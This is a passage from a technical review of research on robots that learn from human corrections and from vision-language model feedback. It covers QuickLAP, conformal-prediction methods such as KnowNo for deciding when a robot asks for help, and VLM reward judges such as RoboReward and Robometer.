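*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) is the closest test of a stronger model as a corrector. In its system, π0.5 proposes a stretch of movement, and Astra either lets part of it run or replaces it with a few steps of its own. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 trials, while Astra alone succeeded in 13. Published results for π0.5 alone on the same mix of tasks give a success rate of about 16%. When paired with π0.5, Astra generated or corrected only 14.4%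 of the steps. The team also tested π0.5 with and without Astra on the same cases from another ten tasks, which used simulated hands, and adding Astra raised the average score from 44.2 to 61.6 out of 100.

So a model can improve a policy's movements without a person's help. But Astra could also change the target, which a bias can't do, and see the effect of each change before making the next. The RoboDojo trials used about 12 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, whereas a person can write one sentence in about a minute and the robot can reuse it. A fair comparison would give Astra the failure videos from Kwon and colleagues and ask it for the same four entries.

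### When a correct reading does harm

A correction can have the right direction, size and timing for the attempt that prompted it but be wrong for the next one. In one of the simulated tasks, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, the correction was "forward a little, down a little, 2.6–2.8 s". The main simulation results count only attempts that had failed, but for this task Kwon and colleagues also replayed the correction on the attempts that had succeeded. It fixed 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures, so the number of successes fell from 41 out of 50 to 38.

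They give a formula for the trade-off:

change in success rate = p r − (1 − p) b

Here p is how often the policy fails on its own, r is the share of failures that the correction recovers, and b is the share of successes that it breaks. For the microwave, p is 0.18, r is 0.56 and b is 0.20, so the correction lowers the success rate by six percentage points. With the same r and b, it would raise the success rate only if the policy failed more than about 26% of the time. The real arm failed nearly every trial in the runs that got a correction, so there were few successes for the correction to break.

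Some of the changes may be luck, because each replay started from the same position but with fresh randomness. If chance alone decided the outcomes, rerunning the attempts without a correction would also lose about 7 of the 41 successes and recover about 7 of the 9 failures. Kwon and colleagues ran no such reruns. GPT-5 mini never succeeded, which suggests that lucky recoveries are rare, unless its corrections also spoiled attempts that would have worked. The evidence therefore suggests but does not show that this correction did harm, and there is no sign that replaying it everywhere helped.

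A correction can cause errors even when the model interprets it correctly. An extra push that closes a gap on one attempt can move the gripper too far on an attempt with no gap. The person was responding to a failure, and she never asked the robot to repeat the correction on every attempt.

### When the format has no place for the intent

If the robot reaches for the wrong bowl and the person says "No, the other bowl", none of the possible tuples captures what they meant. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot express what is missing in over 70% of failing instructions, and connect this to an older problem called *hypothesis space misspecification*.

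*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a person's real preference is outside the robot's hypothesis space, the set of preferences it treats as possible. In one example, the robot can only learn how far to keep a cup from the table. The cup is tilted, and the person twists the arm to bring it upright. Her push also changes the cup's height, so the robot learns a preference about height that she doesn't have, and its path starts to oscillate. More corrections of this kind don't help, because the robot always assumes that one of its hypotheses is right.

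Their remedy is to estimate how well the robot's hypotheses explain each push. Jeon and colleagues' formula for feedback as a choice has a number β for how reliably the teacher chooses. Bobu and colleagues use the same kind of model but calculate β afresh for every correction:

β = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this formula, u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ sets how much effort matters. Suppose u* has a squared size of 1. If the person pushes almost straight down and u has a squared size of 1.5, the difference is 0.5. If she mostly twists and u has a squared size of 9, the difference is 8 and β is one-sixteenth as large. A low β suggests that she was trying to change something the robot has no feature for. The robot then learns less from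 the push, or in the extreme case nothing.

Twelve people tested this on a real arm by correcting the height or the tilt of a cup. Estimating β gave significantly lower regret than trusting every push equally when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but the difference was not significant when the robot had it. With β estimated, participants noticed less unintended learning but did not feel that the robot understood them better. That makes sense, because the robot had avoided learning something false but still could not learn to keep the cup upright.

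The method fails when a feature the robot has happens to fit the person's guidance. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the coffee stayed away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. A larger hypothesis space makes such coincidences more likely, since some hypothesis will fit almost any single correction.

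An interpreter that has to fill in a tuple could make the same mistake with "the other bowl". It might output a large push to the left, and if the bowls stand side by side, the gripper could end up over the intended one. The correction would then appear to work until somebody swapped the bowls. Words have an advantage over pushes here. "The other bowl" plainly refers to a target, so a language model should be able to detect that the tuple has no entry for one. But it can flag this only if its output format includes an option for feedback that doesn't fit.

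## When the model is confident and wrong

Most misreadings fit the output format, so letting the interpreter flag feedback that doesn't fit won't catch them. The interpreter also has to estimate how likely each reading is to be right. A robot can use that estimate to weigh the reading against other evidence, such as a push on the arm, or to decide whether to ask the person what she meant. In both cases, a wrong reading does the most damage when the model is confident in it.

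### Weighing words against the wheel

Abi Nader and colleagues built QuickLAP to learn from speech and physical corrections together. It treats the language model's interpretation of what a person said as uncertain evidence. In the driving version, the car scores routes on up to six weighted features, including its distance from cones, puddles and other cars, and how well it keeps to the centre of its lane. When the driver dislikes what the car is doing, she turns the wheel and says something about it. QuickLAP then subtracts the feature values of the car's planned path from those of the path she steered, and the difference is written ΔΦ.

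A driver's steering alone is ambiguous. If she swerves around a cone, she moves away from both the cone and the centre of the lane. A car that learned only from her steering would infer that she likes driving off-centre. Her words can show which of the two changes she wanted.

GPT-4o processes each remark in two separate calls, both of which also receive ΔΦ. The first call produces a relevance mask. The second proposes how much each feature's weight should change (the shift μ) and a confidence m between 0 and 1.

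The program treats μ as a noisy measurement of the gap between the driver's true weight and the car's current one, much as an engineer would treat a reading from a cheap sensor. The confidence determines the variance of the noise:

σ² = k² (1 − m)² / (ε + m)²

Here k is a scaling constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When k is 1, a confidence of 0.25 gives a variance of about 9, and a confidence of 0.76 gives about 0.1.

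The mask determines Λ, the weight's resistance to change. With the paper's settings, Λ is about 1 for a marked feature and about 1,000,000 for an unmarked one. The steering pushes the weight one way, the old value holds it back, and the language pulls it towards μ. The program finds the change d at which these forces balance:

ΔΦ = Λd + (d − μ) / σ²

Solving for d gives the update:

new weight = old weight + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] ΔΦ + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] μ

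For a marked feature, a large σ² gives nearly all the influence to the steering, and a small σ² gives it to the language.

### A misreading worked through

Suppose the car stays farther from a puddle than it needs to. The driver steers closer, so ΔΦ for the distance from puddles is −1, and she says "Never mind the puddle." The microphone misses the first word, so the model receives "mind the puddle" and proposes a shift of +1. The mask is correct, so Λ is 1.

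| Confidence | σ² | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.1 | +0.82 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 9 | −0.80 |

With the correct shift of −1, the weight would have changed by −1 in every row. When the shift is misread with high confidence, the car responds to its driver steering towards a puddle by becoming more careful about puddles. Her steering was a good correction, but the formula discarded nearly all of it.

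A larger shift can do the same harm at lower confidence. The program caps μ at five times the size of ΔΦ, so the misread shift could have been as large as +5, which would have outweighed the steering at any confidence above about 0.31. The cap prevents a remark from changing a feature that the steering didn't change, because the cap is then zero, but it still allows μ and ΔΦ to point in opposite directions.

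A mask that wrongly omits a feature does a different kind of harm, because it effectively deletes the feature for that correction. If the first call leaves puddles unmarked, Λ rises to 1,000,000, and with σ² at 9 the steering changes the weight by about −0.000001. A swerve ten times as large would change it by only −0.00001.

The formula also has a weakness when the second call returns a confidence of exactly 1. In that case σ² is zero and Λ drops out, so the whole shift goes through even for an unmarked feature, which can override both the mask and the driver. At a confidence of 0.99, only about 1% of the shift would go through.

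### What the confidence has to mean

The derivation assumes that μ is right on average and that the confidence reflects how far off μ is likely to be. The second assumption is about *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 readings a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. QuickLAP needs a more exact match, because with k at 1, a confidence of 0.8 means that the shift is typically within about 0.25 of the true gap. GPT-4o was never trained to use that scale, and the prompt's only instructions about confidence are to give a number and be conservative.

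The first part is also open to doubt. The prompt specifies a magnitude between 0 and 6 in one place and a change "with direction" in another. A model that follows the first instruction can only raise weights, so it could not express "Never mind the puddle" even if it had received every word. The limit of 6 may also be too low. The true weight for distance from cones was 40 in three of the four driving scenes, so unless the car started close to that, even a perfect interpreter's shift would have been too small. This may not have hurt the reported results much, because the error measure compares only the relative sizes of the weights. But a shift that is always too small, or always positive, is a systematic error that further corrections won't average out.

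The confidence also has two definitions. The paper describes it as how precisely the words specify a change, while the prompt asks the model how confident it is in its decision. "Mind the puddle" is precise, but in the example it was a misreading.

Showing the model ΔΦ helps it resolve unclear speech. One participant in the user study pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the system still learned about cones because there was a cone in the scene and no coin. But it also means the language and the steering are no longer independent evidence. If the driver jerks the wheel the wrong way, the model may propose a shift that explains the jerk, and the formula then counts the mistake twice.

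Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating language models is an open problem and that they did not test what happens when the confidence values are off. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that the confidence vision-language models state is persistently miscalibrated, although models that reason with images did notably better. It did not test models that interpret corrections for a robot.

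### Simulated speakers and real ones

In the simulated driving tests, the speaker always wanted the car to avoid cones and used one of six fixed sentences. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.514 with steering alone, 0.277 with the vague remark "Be careful", and 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone".

In these tests, the steering term in the formula seemed unnecessary. In the hardest scene, with four lanes and several cones, puddles and cars, a version that learned only from the language model's shifts had an error of 0.2020, compared with 0.2058 for the full method. A pilot study with 12 expert users of a simulated robot arm also found similar errors for both versions. But the language-only version still used more than language, because its prompt included ΔΦ. When Abi Nader and colleagues also removed ΔΦ, the model could not tell what vague remarks referred to, and the error rose.

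The steering term helped when ordinary drivers taught the car. Fifteen non-experts each used all three methods, with a different scene for each. The full method had a significantly lower error than the language-only version (p = .015), and the drivers ranked it higher (p = .048). They also found it more understandable than learning from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

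Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference to indirect phrasing. Nearly all the simulated sentences referred to an obstacle, and the car has a feature for obstacles. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane". The car has a feature for staying in the centre of a lane but none for which lane it is in, so the model has to guess why the driver wants to move. The steering is easier to use because it shows directly that the driver's path is further from the cone. If the model gives its guess a low confidence, the formula falls back on the steering.

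This explanation is plausible, and the result shows that steering adds information when people speak indirectly. The result is weaker evidence that the confidence values are meaningful, because a formula that always weighted words and steering equally might have done just as well. Replaying the recorded corrections with every confidence fixed at 0.5 would test this.

One driver said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. QuickLAP mostly followed the words, which was right. In the puddle example, the words and the steering conflict in the same way, but following the words is wrong. The formula can't distinguish the two cases, and how closely it follows the words depends on a confidence value that nobody has checked.

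### Asking instead of guessing

The driver knows what she meant, so the robot could ask her. Asking every time would be tiresome, but a robot that asks only when the model reports low confidence will miss the model's confident errors. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a method that decides when to ask by measuring how the model's confidence has related to the right answer in the past.

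Suppose someone says "Place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds "E) an option not listed here". The model then answers its own multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score.

These scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo corrects for this with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. Someone collects practice scenarios and labels the right option in each. With 99 practice scenarios and a target success rate of 85%, the program sets the threshold at the 85th highest score that the right options received. In a new scenario, it keeps every option that scores at least that much. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

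The threshold works because the right option in a new scenario is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, provided the scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones. The right option therefore has at least an 85% chance of being in the top 85, which puts it in the set. This holds however poor the scores are. If the model often gives the right option a low score, the threshold falls, more options pass it, and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, but KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time with it, against a target of 85%. It asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with a better model.

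KnowNo needs the probabilities of the letters, but *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) points out that many robot systems rely on proprietary models that don't provide them. Conformal prediction can also use other scores, such as how often the model gives each answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A guarantee of 85% is an average over all scenarios, so confident misreadings can fall within the permitted 15%. The robot could be right every time the instruction is clear and only half the time when it is not, as long as enough instructions are clear. It could also be right less than 85% of the time when it acts without asking. In tests with a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of scenarios and ended up with a wrong plan in 13%. If all the wrong plans came from the 33% of scenarios in which it didn't ask, it was wrong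 in about 39% of those scenarios.

The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. Ren and colleagues assume that the list of objects given to the model is accurate and that the person answers faithfully.

The practice scenarios have to resemble the ones the robot will meet. Labelling 400 of them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting scenarios in the user's home, with the user stating her true intention each time. Corrections would be harder to label, because the right label for "Not there!" depends on what she had in mind, and somebody would need to ask her soon afterwards. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest conformal prediction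 as a future way to calibrate QuickLAP but have not tried it.

### When the right reading is missing

Conformal prediction can only choose among the options it receives. If the person meant a glass bowl in the cupboard and the model listed only the plastic and the metal one, no threshold can put the glass bowl in the prediction set. The robot may then ask the person to choose between two wrong bowls. Worse, if only one of them is above the threshold, the robot may put it in the microwave without asking.

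Option E lets the person supply the missing answer, provided it is in the set. But it gets into the set only if the model gives it a high enough score, which means rating the list it has just written as possibly incomplete. The guarantee still holds on average if the right answer is missing as often in use as it was in the practice scenarios. It fails for a household whose requests are stranger than those in the practice scenarios, and a model is most likely to misread the remarks of people with unusual preferences.

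Adding a second model may not prevent confident mistakes. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions into formal logic, keeps only the options that pass the threshold for two language models, and asks the user to choose if several remain. If both models make the same mistake, none of the options is correct, and the user can only stop the process, which counts as a failure.

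The missing option matters in practice when a model has to choose between movements. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, studied a robot whose policy proposes several movements. A second program predicts the outcome of each movement, and a VLM describes that outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The VLM then picks the description that best fits the instruction. When none of the movements would work, the uncalibrated VLM might still pick one.

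Yuan and colleagues added a "none of the above" option and used conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. If one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the arm and learns from what she does. It doesn't ask about her intent in that case because no answer can teach the policy a movement it doesn't know. Their method did 30% better in ambiguous scenarios than earlier methods without calibration.

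Yuan and colleagues also made a sensible choice about instructions with more than one acceptable reading. They calibrate the threshold so that every suitable option tends to stay in the set, which makes the robot more likely to ask than to guess an unstated preference. KnowNo's version for such instructions needs only one acceptable option in the set, which suits someone who asks for a soda and doesn't mind which. The better approach depends on whether the person left the choice open or forgot to state a preference, and the robot can't tell that from the words.

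### Do robots ask at the right moments?

A robot could meet its target by asking at random, if it asked often enough. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether robots ask when the instruction is unclear. They wrote 1,000 pairs of nearly identical kitchen tasks. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", in a kitchen with both a ceramic mug and a glass one. The robot should ask which mug to use in the second task. It shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because most people would consider the answer obvious.

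KnowNo and two similar methods did badly. Depending on the model, the robot usually either never asked or always asked. With GPT-4, KnowNo's set of options was larger for the ambiguous version in only 16% of pairs in the results table, and in the paper's text, the figure for most methods is below 10%. The models usually scored one option much higher than the rest, so the set contained only that option. In most cases, simply asking the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" captured what the user wanted more often.

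On the original KnowNo tasks, which have three or four objects and one step, Ivanova and colleagues got results close to the published ones. The method therefore works as described on simple scenes but has trouble with longer tasks and more objects. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones may distinguish the pairs better.

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) ran the most recent test, on small models from three families, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. His system estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then compares the expected costs of acting, asking and refusing. In his table of costs, acting on an ambiguous instruction costs 5 and asking about a clear one costs 1. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, acting costs 5(1 − p) on average and asking costs p, so the robot should act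 only if p is above 5/6. If the alternative is an unsafe instruction, for which acting costs 20 and asking costs 2, p has to be above 18/19. An owner who finds questions more annoying can raise the cost of asking without recalibrating anything.

The probabilities combine ten repeated answers with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, impossible and risky the instruction is. The ten answers were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the instructions. Derner fitted the combination to 432 labelled household instructions. On new household instructions, the average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the model chose an action itself and 0.57 when the prompt also stated the costs. The system acted on none of the 142 unsafe instructions, even after a scripted user insisted. However, it acted on only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model chose for itself, so the added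 safety comes with questions the owner finds pointless.

The same settings worked in a factory cell and on a delivery robot, where the average cost was 0.05. A rule based on conformal prediction did equally well there, although its guarantee does not hold when the environment changes. All these tests used text rather than a moving robot.

CATWAY assigns no penalty for acting on a clear instruction, whatever the robot then does. It therefore leaves out the error that matters most for an interpreter, which is misreading the instruction. If a person says "the glass mug" and the model picks the ceramic one, CATWAY still counts the decision not to ask as correct.

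### Questions people can answer

Asking helps only if the answer is informative. A robot can sometimes work out the object missing from an instruction by watching a demonstration, but if it has only the words, it needs to ask a question the person can answer correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) argues that most methods choose the question that best divides the remaining candidates and pay too little attention to how easy it is to answer. Hard questions produce wrong or hesitant answers, which lead to more questions. The paper's system uses a vision-language model to list the visible attributes of each candidate object, then asks about one that both separates the candidates well and is easy for people to judge, repeating this until one object is left.

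If a robot has to choose among four mugs of different materials, two of them red, asking about the material could identify the right one in a single question. But someone who can't tell porcelain from stoneware at a glance may guess wrong, and the robot will then confidently fetch the wrong mug. Asking whether the mug is red rules out only half the candidates, but the answer will probably be reliable.

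Some robots ask for clarification only when they can't work out what the person meant. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot first tries to work out which object "that" refers to. If it can't, a language model writes a question for the user. This saves the user's time, but the robot won't ask if it has settled on the wrong object.

When a spoken correction comes with a push or a turn of the wheel, the robot could also ask a question if the two conflict. In the puddle example, the driver steered towards the puddle while the model interpreted the words as a request for more distance from it. QuickLAP blends the two signals into a single number. A car could instead ask "Closer to the puddle, or further away?" when they have opposite signs. This would have caught both the missed "never" and the driver who said "stay away" while steering the wrong way, without relying on the model's confidence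 in its own reading. It would not help when the steering and the misreading agree.

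## When the model judges in the person's place

A robot can ask what a person meant only if the person is there to answer. Researchers would like robots to practise for hours with nobody watching, so some use a vision-language model to give feedback in the person's place. The model has no human remark to misread, but it can misjudge what happened in front of the camera or what the person would have thought of it.

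### From a task description to a policy

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A researcher types a goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally, and a simulated robot starts to practise. The program stores pictures of the scene, and at intervals it draws random pairs and queries the VLM twice about each pair. In the first query, the VLM describes both pictures and any difference in how well they achieve the goal. In the second, it turns that answer into a preference label: 0 if the first picture is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the answer is inconclusive or reports no difference. The program discards the pairs labelled −1.

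The program uses the remaining labels to train a reward model with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for people's choices between clips, applied here to single pictures. The robot then learns to reach scenes that score highly. The VLM compares pictures from the robot's new attempts, and each time the reward model changes, the program recalculates the reward for everything the robot has done so far.

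Wang and colleagues got worse results on all seven tasks they tried when they asked the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison, though scoring is simpler. For opening a drawer, most of the scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. A comparison can still show which of two nearly closed drawers is open further.

On six of the seven tasks, the robot did at least as well with the VLM's labels as with labels computed from the simulator's own reward function. It did better with the VLM's labels when sweeping a cube into a hole, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the simulator's function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The VLMs, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, are long out of date, but the procedure would work the same way with a newer model.

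The VLM's labels agreed with the simulator's reward function more often than they disagreed, and they were most reliable when the two pictures showed very different amounts of progress. In the sweeping task, some labels counted as errors may have been sensible, because the reward function gave credit for grasping the cube and a VLM that ignored grasping would sometimes disagree with it.

A later system, PLARE, does without the reward model. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the robot learns from recorded attempts and does not practise. The VLM, a version of Gemini, compares short segments of these attempts, seeing the first, middle and last frame of each. The labels then train the policy directly. For each segment, the program calculates how likely the policy would be to take the recorded actions:

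S = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ, γ gives later steps less weight, and α is a scaling constant. The predicted probability that segment 1 is the better one is

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(λS₂))

where λ is another constant. Suppose that each segment is a single action from the same state, and that α, γ and λ are all 1. If the policy gives both actions a probability of 0.5, P is also 0.5. If the label favours the first action, training might move the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, which raises P to 0.8. The policy has become more likely to do what the VLM preferred, without any score for how good the action was.

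Working without a reward model saves PLARE computing time and leaves fewer parts to tune, but it also gives engineers less to inspect. An engineer can show a reward model a new picture and check the score, but with PLARE she has only the labels and the finished policy.

Luu and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, with 10,000 comparisons that took about ten hours to collect. They also trained a policy on the correct labels.

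| Task | Labels that were correct | Success with the VLM's labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Slide a plate | 81% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Open a door | 70% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

The averages were 70% and 78%, compared with 52% for a robot that imitated all the recorded attempts, about half of which had failed. Three of the tasks had almost the same share of wrong labels, but the errors lowered performance by as little as 2 points on one and nearly 19 on another, so label accuracy alone doesn't predict how well the robot will learn.

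The figures slightly overstate how well the method works. Luu and colleagues limited the effect of bad labels with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They chose the amount of dropout for each task by checking which gave the highest success rate, but a robot that relied on the VLM to recognise success would have no independent success rate to check. On a real arm that had to pick up a banana and open a drawer, PLARE did better than the other methods, but each task had only ten trials.

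### What the description leaves out

In both systems, the judge's only information about the person's wishes is one phrase that somebody wrote before training. For the door task, Luu and colleagues asked for the safe door to be open "as large as possible". That phrase doesn't convey that someone who only wants to take out her passport would be happy with a half-open door, or that she would mind if it swung into a lamp.

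A longer description would help only with the preferences the person can list in advance. She discovers others only by watching the robot, as the teacher who called out "Not there!" may have done, and she no longer watches when a model judges in her place. If the robot develops a habit she dislikes, the model may reward it thousands of times before she sees the result.

The VLM may also be unable to see what the person would object to. For the drawer, the sweeping task and a task with a football, Wang and colleagues removed the robot from the pictures to focus the VLM on the objects. This is sensible for checking whether the drawer is open, but the VLM then can't tell whether the arm moved gently or came close to somebody's face. Even with the robot in view, a still picture doesn't show speed, and three frames show very little of it.

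### How well judges recognise success

Whether a task succeeded is the easier question, and the evidence on it is much better. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 videos of real robots of 14 types. Each model was given a video and an instruction and scored the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A 4 meant the robot had missed one minor requirement, and a 3 meant it had missed a major one or several.

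Most collections of robot videos contain only successes, so they can't be used to test whether a judge recognises failure. Lee and colleagues made failures from successful videos by cutting some short, before the robot finished the task, and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress at putting the pepper on a shelf and none at cleaning the pot. To include failures that had happened naturally, they also added 1,000 attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people run robots on tasks of their own choosing and score the results.

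The table gives the average distance between each model's score and the correct one. Always answering 3 would give an average distance of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common.

| Model | All videos | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
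| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The researchers made RoboReward 8B by training Qwen3-VL 8B on about 45,000 scored examples. The training cut the model's error by a quarter and put a small open model ahead of every commercial model tested. The newest models in the test date from December 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, so newer models were not always better.

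GPT-5 mini's second place is surprising because it could not write a single usable correction for a robot arm. Its rank may be partly due to how the researchers built the benchmark. GPT-5 mini helped write the altered instructions, checked the proposed scores, and rejected those it judged wrong. A human annotator then reviewed each example with GPT-5 mini's reasoning on the screen, and the researchers discarded any example the annotator rejected. The remaining examples are therefore largely ones on which GPT-5 mini and one person agreed. On the RoboArena videos, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini did no better than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. This is consistent with the benchmark favoring GPT-5 mini but doesn't prove it, since the RoboArena videos differ from the others in many ways.

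An average also hides how much the models' errors vary between collections of videos. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection and 1.37 on another. Someone setting up a model as a judge for a new robot in a new kitchen can't tell from the benchmark which figure to expect.

Some of the errors are ones no person would make. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained to reason about robots and estimate their progress. In one video, the robot failed to grasp a drawer handle, the gripper collapsed beside it, and the drawer stayed shut, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot pulled the drawer open and the model gave it 2. In a third, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air at the end, and the model again gave it 5.

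Lee and colleagues asked the same model to describe these videos in detail. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But its description of the failed attempt had the fingers closing round the handle and the arm dragging the box back, while its description of the successful one ended with the gripper in front of the handle, ready to grasp. The researchers suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. That is plausible, although a description written afterwards may not reflect how the model reached its score.

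They also trained a real robot arm with each source of reward, starting from a policy that nearly always failed. The percentages are success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward 8B and the person could be due to chance on either task, but the gap between Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and the person is too large for that. A specialised judge can therefore teach a robot a simple task nearly as well as a person who marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The person in this experiment did not say what was wrong with an attempt or which of two successes she preferred, so the experiment compares the judge with a very limited kind of human teaching.

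### Judging by comparison

A five-point score is hard to define for a failed attempt, because the robot may make progress, lose it and make some again. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge partly on comparisons, which need no such score. Given a video, their model, Robometer, estimates the robot's progress at every frame and whether the task is complete. Given two, it also predicts which attempt did the task better.

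The training data contain over a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures that nobody had scored. The program builds comparisons from them automatically:

- It prefers an expert's attempt to a failed attempt at the same task.
- It prefers an attempt at the task in the instruction to an attempt at some other task.
- It prefers a video that runs forwards to a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

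Liang and colleagues call these labels preferences, as is usual in the field, but the labels record which attempt got further, not which one anybody preferred.

To test the judges, the researchers collected 976 new videos at three universities and sorted the attempts at each task into failed, suboptimal and successful. They scored each judge from −1 to 1 on how well it reproduced this order. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The smaller version of RoboReward scored 0.50 and the larger one 0.47. GPT-5 mini, prompted to estimate progress from shuffled frames, scored 0.19. Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained on the same data as RoboReward, so part of its lead comes from its method and not just from more data.

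Robometer's rewards also worked better for training. A real arm learning to put a bowl on a table went from 20% success to 85% in about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, and reached 55% with those of the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which also ended the attempt early because the reward model's output determined when the task was finished.

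Robometer's results, like RoboReward's, come from the group that built it, and the two groups used different robots and tasks. No person gave rewards in the Robometer experiments, so they don't show how close Robometer comes to a human judge. Liang and colleagues point out that their model works from images, with no information on contact forces or the firmness of a grip. It may miss a loose grip until the object falls.

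### Success and taste

A model's judgment can match a person's on whether the robot delivered her coffee but differ on how the robot should have carried it. RoboReward's rules score only the final state, with no time limit. A robot that carries the mug over her laptop therefore gets the same score of 5 as one that goes around it, as long as the mug ends up in the right place.

A single agreement rate can hide this. Suppose a judge picks the attempt the person prefers 95% of the time when one attempt succeeded and the other failed, but guesses when both succeeded. If 80 of every 100 pairs contain a success and a failure, and the other 20 contain two successes, the judge agrees with her 86% of the time. If the robot improves until those proportions are reversed, the same judge agrees with her only 59% of the time, because most comparisons are now between two successes and depend on her taste.

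No one in the four studies was asked which of two successful attempts they preferred, so this line of work provides almost no evidence on how well substitute judges match one person's taste in robot behaviour. Amin and colleagues came closer by testing predictions of which movement a person would prefer, but their system had learned from demonstrations of what the person wanted.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people pairs of successful attempts that differ in speed, in route or in how close the robot comes to other objects, and compare each person's choices with the judge's. They would need to show some pairs twice to measure how consistently each person chooses, because that limits how often the judge can be expected to agree with them. They would also need to report the results for each person separately. If six people out of ten prefer the faster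 robot, a judge that always chooses speed agrees with 60% of the answers but is wrong every time for the other four people. RoboArena would be a natural place to start, because its evaluators recorded which of two attempts they preferred as well as the progress scores, which were all that Lee and colleagues used.

### When the model overrules the teacher

Some systems keep the human teacher but use a model to check and correct her feedback. In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Nazir and Banerjee, 2025), a language model labels each of the teacher's scores as correct or biased and replaces the biased ones. The main test is a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. A small Mistral model receives a description of the car's situation and last action, whether there was a collision, and the teacher's score. In one example, the model changed the score for a step that ended in a collision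 from 4.0 to −1.5.

The "human" feedback came from three sets of rules that Nazir and Banerjee wrote by hand, one ideal and two biased, and no people took part. The table shows some of the scores under the ideal and aggressive rules.

| What the car does | Ideal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | +1 | −2 |
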